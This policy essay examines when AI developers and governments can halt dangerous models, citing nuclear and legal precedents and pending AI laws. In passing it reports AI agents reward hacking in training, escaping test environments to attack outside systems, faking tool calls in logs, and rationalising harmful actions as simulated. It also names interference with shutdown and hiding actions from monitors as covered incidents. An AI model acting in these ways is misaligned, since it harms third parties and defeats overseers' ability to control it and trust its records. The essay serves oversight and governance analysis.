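Once a company has stopped a dangerous system, it has less reason to tell anybody, because the immediate risk has gone and a report would only embarrass it. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without completing the task). In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

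Both precautions were sensible, and neither was an emergency halt. But Anthropic now suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to the breaches from April to July. A regulator who had heard about the freeze in April could have asked what else the models might have learned from the flawed environments.

A hurried halt can also destroy evidence. Switching off a machine erases its working memory. Rebuilding one, as OpenAI did with its package store in early July, can erase an intruder's traces unless engineers copy them first. If a company reverts to an earlier version of a model and deletes the later one, nobody can examine the behaviour that caused the alarm.

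The harm from false alarms depends mostly on what the halt stops. If a monitor wrongly reported an escape once in every 10,000 test runs, it would raise about 14 false alarms across the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The company would hardly notice losing 14 tests, but 14 interruptions to a public service would drive customers away. Frequent false alarms also make staff careless. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings about training environments as false positives and left flawed environments in use.

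Under the nuclear rules, a plant must report any unplanned trip of a running reactor, even if a faulty signal caused it. For many other safety systems, it must report only activations with a valid cause. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise, requiring a report on every emergency halt of a public service, but on a halted test only if the alarm proves genuine.

The hardest problem is that a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. In its August post, Anthropic separates decisions a company can make by itself from limits on the whole field, which it thinks require coordination between government and industry. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. "Lawful" matters because competitors that privately agree to stop work could be accused of breaking competition law. Anthropic benefits from presenting its caution as a problem for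 the whole industry, but its argument fits the incentives described earlier.

Faster reporting could ease this problem a little. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted the search that led to Anthropic's halt two days later. If a regulator had received OpenAI's report on 27 June or in late May, it could have asked every developer to look for the same behaviour. Others might then have stopped too, and the first company would have lost less by stopping.

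### What a sound rule would contain

A halt rule should name a person who has authority to stop a model at any hour. In a nuclear plant, the senior operator has this authority. OpenAI's published chronology does not show who could have overruled the on-call staff on 27 June. A developer's duty officer should be outside the team whose work would stop, and should be able to end a test or a training run alone. For a public service, the officer might need the agreement of a second person, who should also be on duty.

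Software has to make the fastest decisions. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The officer then decides whether to stop other runs as well. Companies cannot rely on a model to stop itself. Of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure, only the newest, an internal research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

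The rule should protect a halt made in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Customers could not sue over the interruption, and the company could not punish the officer. This protection should be limited as it is in aviation, where a pilot may depart from the rules only as far as the emergency requires. A developer that kept a service off long after the danger had passed, or that invented a danger to escape a contract, would lose the protection. A developer would still be liable for whatever it did to create the danger.

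Before restarting anything, the company should preserve the model version, the agents' transcripts and the network logs, and keep copies where the agents cannot reach them. Engineers can often cut a machine's connections and leave it running while they copy its memory. Hoefer notes that the voluntary federal practices of October also call for stronger controls before a system resumes.

The reporting deadline should start with the halt, which has an exact time, unlike the discovery of an incident. One hour is realistic for the company to telephone and identify the model, the level of the halt and anything still running. The law could allow a day for a test that stopped before its agent reached anybody else's systems. It should exempt planned drills, as the nuclear rule does, and the frequent routine interruptions in large training runs. The report should also cover behaviour that the company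 cannot yet explain, which SB 53's short list of report contents omits.

If the reporting deadline starts with a halt, a company can avoid it by carrying on, as OpenAI did on 27 June. The duty officer should therefore record every decision to continue after a serious alert and the reasons for it. If the alert concerned an agent that had crossed its limits, the company should have to report the decision as quickly as it would report a halt.

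For restarts, the government could copy the European trial rules but set itself a deadline. A developer might submit its reasons for resuming and proceed after 48 hours unless the agency objected. Officials would need the capacity to read the submission in that time, so a state with few specialists should reserve the procedure for the most serious halts.

### Should some halts be compulsory?

California has considered compulsory shutdown rules since 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down before starting to train it, according to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025). The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to describe when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.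 The bill thus addressed disruption to hospitals and utilities without requiring anyone to wait for approval. But the shutdown clause mainly required the ability to halt, because each developer would have decided when to use it.

When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Mission Local reported that eight members of Congress from California had urged him to reject it, calling the risks "hypothetical". In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 at least require developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models. Bennett stressed that this would not require developers to have that ability. The law that Newsom signed did not require a kill switch.

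Newsom changed course after the summer's attacks. In September he asked state agencies how California could require a shutdown capability, CalMatters reported, and their November recommendations include a Risk Containment Protocol. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes it as a verified plan for companies to shut down their models "if needed". Large developers would have to demonstrate that the plan works, according to CalMatters. This goes further than SB 1047's shutdown clause because someone outside the company would check in advance that it can shut down its models. The announcement does not specify an event at which the company itself must stop, so only the state's backstop power would compel a halt.

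A drill before the July halt at OpenAI would probably have revealed that the company could not list all its running copies, one of which stayed in use until 29 July. A drill would not have changed the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

A duty to halt would address that decision directly. It would give a junior engineer on a night shift a clear instruction, and a manager with a deadline could not talk the engineer out of following it. It would also apply to every covered developer, so a company that stopped would know that its rivals must stop in the same circumstances. Nuclear regulation also has precedents for this. A newer American reactor must shut down after an earthquake above a set strength, and its operator must show the NRC that the features needed for safe operation have no functional damage before the reactor can restart.

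A dangerous tendency in a model is harder to measure than an earthquake. A law might require a halt when a model fails a safety test, but that trigger would have missed the July breaches. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as those breaches revealed. Companies might also run fewer tests, or choose easier ones, if a bad result forced them to stop. And if a rule could shut down a public service automatically, an attacker who knew the trigger could set it off and cut off the hospitals that use the service.

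No duty can make a developer halt copies of a model that other people run. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that anyone can already download and alter countless open models, many of them from overseas.

These objections to compulsory halts are strong for public services but weak for tests and training runs. A company can tell from its logs that an agent has reached a system outside its permitted limits, and stopping a test or training run harms almost nobody outside the company. The law could make the halt automatic in such cases, even if staff think the behaviour looks harmless. At OpenAI, such a rule would have applied in late May and again on 27 June. The duty officer should still decide whether to halt a service that customers rely on, because the right choice depends on who would lose access and what else they could use.

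## What a government must know before it orders a shutdown

A government needs a shutdown power for when a developer has not stopped a dangerous system, or has not stopped enough of it. Before officials use that power, they have to establish what the model did, whether it is still doing it, how much harm could follow and which machines an order would have to cover. Victims, cloud companies and the government's own tests can supply some of this information. The rest has to come from the developer, whose decision the officials may be about to overrule.

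### Sorting urgent reports from the rest

In California, AI developers use the same online portal to report critical safety incidents and to submit periodic summaries of catastrophic risk, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public can use it too. Officials have to pick out the urgent reports from the rest. In Australia, nobody read OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal for almost 36 hours.

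SB 53 requires so little in a report that the official's first step will usually be a telephone call to the company.

A first reading of an urgent report can be unreliable. Suppose that 5 of every 100 reports marked urgent describe a real emergency, and that an official flags 90% of the real emergencies and 10% of the other reports. The official will flag about 14 reports, of which only 32% will be real. If a second, equally accurate official also flags a report, the chance that it is real rises to 81%, but only if the two officials' errors are independent. If both rely on the same summary from the developer, the second check adds almost nothing.

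If the developer says nothing, the government may hear from a victim, an evaluator or an employee instead. Victims often cannot name the model involved, and Hugging Face could not when it announced the July intrusion. California's November recommendations would help a little. CalMatters reports that they would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know which system was involved and have less to fear from the company's managers.

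### Checking the developer's account

An agency can check some claims without the developer's help. Victims have logs of what reached them, and a cloud company can see whether a customer's machines are running, though not necessarily what a model is doing on them. Government specialists can test a public model. But if a model is unreleased and runs on the developer's own computers, only the developer has the transcripts, the list of copies and the model itself.

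A developer's honest mistakes may be harder for a government to catch than its lies. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff would presumably have told a regulator that the hacking test could continue, because they believed it. To learn about the message board and the movement between machines, an official would have had to ask what the agents had done, not only what the staff had concluded. Officials should therefore ask for facts and raw logs before the company's assessment. Even logs can be inaccurate. OpenAI's agents had faked some of their tool calls, and a developer could pass on such records in good faith.

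A developer that deliberately misleads officials will usually face a penalty only after the emergency is over, and subpoenas and sworn testimony also take time. As a quicker remedy, a law could let officials presume that the system is still running and the danger continues if the developer does not answer them within two hours. This presumption would be unfair to a company whose engineers were busy containing the problem, so someone other than those engineers should be responsible for answering.

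The US government's June directive against Anthropic is the best-documented case of officials acting before they had settled what their evidence meant. In thezvi's *AI #173*, Mowshowitz reports that officials called Dario Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut Fable 5 down. By his account, the jailbreak was a request to fix a piece of code, which led the model to find weaknesses that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also found easily. Mowshowitz opposed the order, so his account is not neutral, but it suggests that officials could test the other models on the same code before issuing an order.

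A jailbreak is also weak evidence by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute found "vulnerabilities in every system [it] tested", according to a report on the dispute that MeriTalk describes. If every model has such weaknesses, officials need to know how much more an attacker could do with this model than with one already on sale.

### How certain officials need to be

A standard of proof sets how convinced a decision-maker must be before acting. American police need reasonable suspicion to stop somebody briefly and probable cause to make an arrest. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, but they require clear and convincing evidence in some serious matters.

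The ordinary civil standard of proof, that a claim is more likely true than not, would be much too demanding for an emergency halt if it applied to the catastrophe itself. In the earlier hypothetical, a halt cost society $100 million and the possible harm was $10 billion, so stopping was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above 1%. Under the civil standard, an agency would have to leave the system running at a 40% risk, accepting an expected loss of $4 billion to save $100 million.

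On the other hand, a 1% standard for everything would let officials act on rumours. A better rule would separate what has happened from what might follow. It could require officials to show, on solid evidence, that a particular model did a particular thing, such as taking control of machines outside its test, and then let them order a halt even if a catastrophe was still unlikely. The law would have to list the kinds of conduct that qualify, or the June dispute could recur. In that dispute, people could agree that Fable 5 would fix code and still disagree about whether that was dangerous.

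A broader order should also require stronger evidence. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to suspend one hacking test for six hours, but closing a service that hospitals use should require an independent check of the main facts.

### What each design demands

A European Union law in force lets officials restrict a general-purpose model. California's plan is a set of recommendations, and the two American federal designs are a bill and an unpublished draft.

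| Design | What somebody must establish | Who decides | When a court can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | An imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control, and a developer that cannot or will not act | State officials | After the order takes effect |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident "has occurred" | Secretary of Homeland Security | After the order takes effect |
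| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Before any order |
| EU AI Act | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | After the Commission's decision |

Accounts of California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, differ on how strong the evidence for a shutdown must be. The report, dated 16 November, reportedly requires a credible reason to see an imminent threat, while UA.News writes of compelling evidence. An official who knew all that OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June might have had a credible reason to worry about losing control of the agents, but hardly compelling evidence. Legislators should choose deliberately between these two standards.

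State officials would also have to find that the developer cannot or will not deal with the danger. This condition gives the developer, which knows more than the state, the first chance to act. Al Bayan reports that the state would intervene directly only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. But a developer can believe it has contained a danger when it has not. OpenAI thought it had stopped all work with the model behind the Hugging Face attack, then found another version from the same family still in use. California could handle such cases by setting a deadline for the developer to prove that its halt is complete, and treating a missed deadline as inability to act.

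The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, in the sponsors' copy dated 13 July, would allow a shutdown order only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, so the threat of one would not be enough. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors have described the power more broadly. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the secretary could order a shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

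The bill requires a past incident, but several kinds of covered incident need no victim. They include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability or action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Misuse is a bigger gap. If intelligence officers learned that terrorists were using a model to develop a weapon, and the model was working as designed, the bill would not cover the case. It covers harm only from conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, and only once at least 10 people have died or the damage has reached $100 million.

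The bill's exclusion of structured testing is also a problem, because it might exempt the Hugging Face attack. The sponsors' copy predates Hugging Face's announcement by three days, so its drafters were probably not thinking of agents that escape from a test and attack somebody else. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The government might still lose, because the bill does not cover unreleased models like the one OpenAI was testing. Congress could fix both problems by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test and covering unreleased models.

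H.R. 9917 is stronger on what happens after an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of its operation), warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review, so officials would not have to rely on the company's word. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in five times that amount each day, but the attorney general could also ask a court to force it to comply.

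Anthropic's draft gives officials the least freedom. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Because assessments are periodic, a danger that appears the day after one ends could go unassessed until the next one. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that developers would also report critical safety incidents directly to the Commerce Department. That gives the department another source, but the source is the developer, whose errors and omissions evaluators should help to correct.

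Anthropic's draft AI bill would not let the Commerce Department suspend a model alone, and it would bar every other federal agency from doing so. A directive like the one that targeted Anthropic in June would presumably need a judge's approval. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, although it supports government intervention in principle, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

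### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the widest powers to collect evidence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks even if the provider has answered every question. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through programming interfaces or other technical means.

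Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced a serious and substantiated concern. The Act does not set that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which need only be necessary and appropriate. The stronger measure oddly has the vaguer test, though a court would probably still expect good evidence for it.

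A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a qualified alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, so the Commission does not have to wait for the developer to volunteer a concern. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses a request for information or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these powers in August 2026. They are better suited to an investigation lasting weeks than to an emergency lasting hours. EU rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts against it. The Commission can act sooner if the case is too urgent for a prior hearing, but it must then hear the company as soon as it can. Its main penalty for a developer that does not comply is still a fine, and even a large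 fine may come long after the emergency.

### Before or after a court hears the evidence

A judge who hears both sides first can stop a mistaken or malicious order before it does damage, but the system may keep running during the hearing. To extend the earlier figures, suppose a halt costs society $10 million a day, and a dangerous system causes 5% of a possible $10 billion loss each day it runs. If a hearing takes three days, halting first costs $30 million, while waiting carries an expected loss of $1.5 billion times the probability that the system is dangerous. Halting first is cheaper when that probability exceeds 2%.

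A faster court would reduce the harm from a mistake in either direction, but by the same proportion, so the 2% would not change. The calculation assumes that harm accumulates evenly, but an agent that copies itself to outside servers may do most of the damage in its first hour, before any court could sit. It also assumes that officials honestly report what they believe, which a court is supposed to check.

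The US Supreme Court has long let officials act before a hearing when public safety is at risk. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it allowed the city to seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten immediately, since the owner could sue afterwards if the food had been sound. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal power to close dangerous surface mines at once. The law had fairly objective criteria, and mine operators could get a prompt decision on temporary relief.

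Errors would take longer to correct under H.R. 9917. A company has 48 hours to petition the secretary, who has five days to answer. The petition does not suspend the order, and it fails if the secretary does not answer in time. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. California's order would also take effect immediately, though UA.News reports that a developer could seek a temporary injunction against it.

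Holding a hearing before a shutdown need not take very long. American federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes after hearing from only one side. Much of the delay under Anthropic's draft would come earlier, while the evaluator finished its assessment and the Commerce Department decided what to do. A compromise would let officials order a narrow halt immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge had confirmed it. The agency would have to organize its evidence within those three days, and a developer with a good answer would not have to wait weeks to give it.

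### Mistakes, retaliation and rights

The strongest reason to distrust a shutdown power is the federal government's treatment of Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for entities tied to foreign adversaries. On 27 August a federal court in California found the designation unlawful. According to Faegre Drinker, the court held that it was retaliation for Anthropic's insistence on safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's ban dated from February, so the company waited about six months for that judgment, and an official with a shutdown power could do much more damage in that time.

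Anthropic's case also shows which rights an order may affect. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* lists claims under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. A shutdown order could lead to both claims, since it may disable a tool that people use to write and publish, and it deprives a company of income from its property. An order that stops an agent from attacking other computers is much easier to defend than one that responds to a model's opinions. The law should limit shutdown powers to dangerous conduct and bar officials from using them in response to lawful speech by the model, its users or the company.

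Even an order with a proper motive can do harm. After the June directive, more than a hundred executives from cybersecurity and technology companies argued in a letter to the administration that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They were customers who wanted their tools back, but their point is sound. A halt that takes a model away from people fixing software flaws may help the attackers the government fears.

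The Trump administration objects more broadly to regulation. CSIS describes a federal strategy of removing perceived obstacles to AI innovation so that the United States prevails against China. CalMatters reported that in September Trump called proposals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". His White House accord leaves oversight to companies, their auditors and their boards. The case for this approach is serious, because developers usually understand their models better than officials do and a needless halt could help a foreign rival. But self-policing fails when the developer has misjudged the danger or expects others to bear most of the harm.

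The administration has also had the power to intervene. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June directive as an unprecedented use of export controls that raised doubts about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Amodei supported a government power to restrict dangerous technologies but thought the concern in this case was vague and came from a misunderstanding. If officials will intervene anyway, a law that states the evidence they need protects developers better than an improvised use of another law.

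### Limits on an order

California's recommendations would limit how officials use the power to order a halt, which addresses part of the case against it. According to UA.News, an order would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the state would withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. Al Bayan reports that a complete shutdown would be a last resort. H.R. 9917 requires an order to be proportionate and lists useful intermediate steps for its planned rules, such as slowing a model's output, disabling one capability or moving a service to an earlier version.

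The least restrictive measure is hard to identify without the developer's help. An official may not know that an agent's network access can be cut without closing the service, or that closing the service would leave internal copies running. But the developer has a reason to understate the danger and to call a narrow measure sufficient. In the first call, officials should ask the developer for several options and what each would leave running, then have an evaluator or cloud company check the answer.

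An order may also last indefinitely if it ends only when the developer proves that its model is safe. Mowshowitz reported that the government wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable 5 returned. He considered this impossible because the supposed flaw was the model's skill at repairing code. The controls ended on 30 June, but some analysts criticised the reversal as lacking transparency, according to MeriTalk. Outsiders could not easily tell what had made the models acceptable. An order should therefore state at the start which facts would end it, such as confirmation that an agent no longer has its stolen credentials.

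American securities regulation has a useful precedent for a fixed time limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a prior hearing. It once kept a company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not renew a suspension on the same facts. A shutdown law should have the same rule, so that officials who want more time must show a judge new facts.

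After every California order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. H.R. 9917 requires a report to Congress about the incident and the action but sets no deadline. An agency that reviews its own order may be reluctant to find fault with it, so an independent inspector would be more credible. The review should also cover the urgent reports that officials decided not to act on, so that the government learns about dangers it missed as well as needless halts.

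### Could officials judge a report within hours?

There is little direct evidence of how quickly a government could establish the facts, and it gives no reason for confidence. OpenAI's responders had full access to its systems. They found agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July but did not connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July. An agency starting from a short report would need longer unless the developer's engineers did most of the work. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw, although it only had to check its own website.

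No published exercise appears to have measured how long a government would take to get from an incident report to a shutdown order, though some have tested related skills. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and another that September. The exercises informed a playbook for sharing information voluntarily, which is a different task from deciding whether to stop a model against its developer's wishes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines the federal government's readiness through three hypothetical scenarios, including one in which a system escapes human control. It proposes improvements but does not time officials at work.

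Even legal powers that seem strong depend on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's staff and tools allowed. Emergencies are harder to staff for because officials cannot schedule them. The institute notes, however, that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

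A first response would need only a small staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five full-time posts, so keeping two, a specialist in AI agents and a specialist in computer security, would take about ten. They would need computers to search large logs and contracts with outside evaluators they could call at night. They would also need to know the developers' systems in advance, including the internal ones, or they would spend the first hours of an emergency finding out what an unreleased model was. California may find the computers easier to obtain than the people. Its recommendations include a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, and the state could reserve part of that service for emergencies.

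Legislation is unlikely to settle these questions quickly. H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. Like the AI Incident Reporting Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches might attract large majorities in both parties, but calls the evidence unclear. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. In California, Governor-elect Becerra has promised legislation that would include "real shutdown authority".

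California's Office of Emergency Services could rehearse a shutdown decision without new authority. It could give officials the facts that OpenAI's staff had on 27 June, let them phone people playing the company's engineers, and ask for a decision within four hours. In some runs the engineers would be honest but mistaken, and in others they would withhold the message board. The office could then count how often officials asked for the logs and how often they stopped the test.
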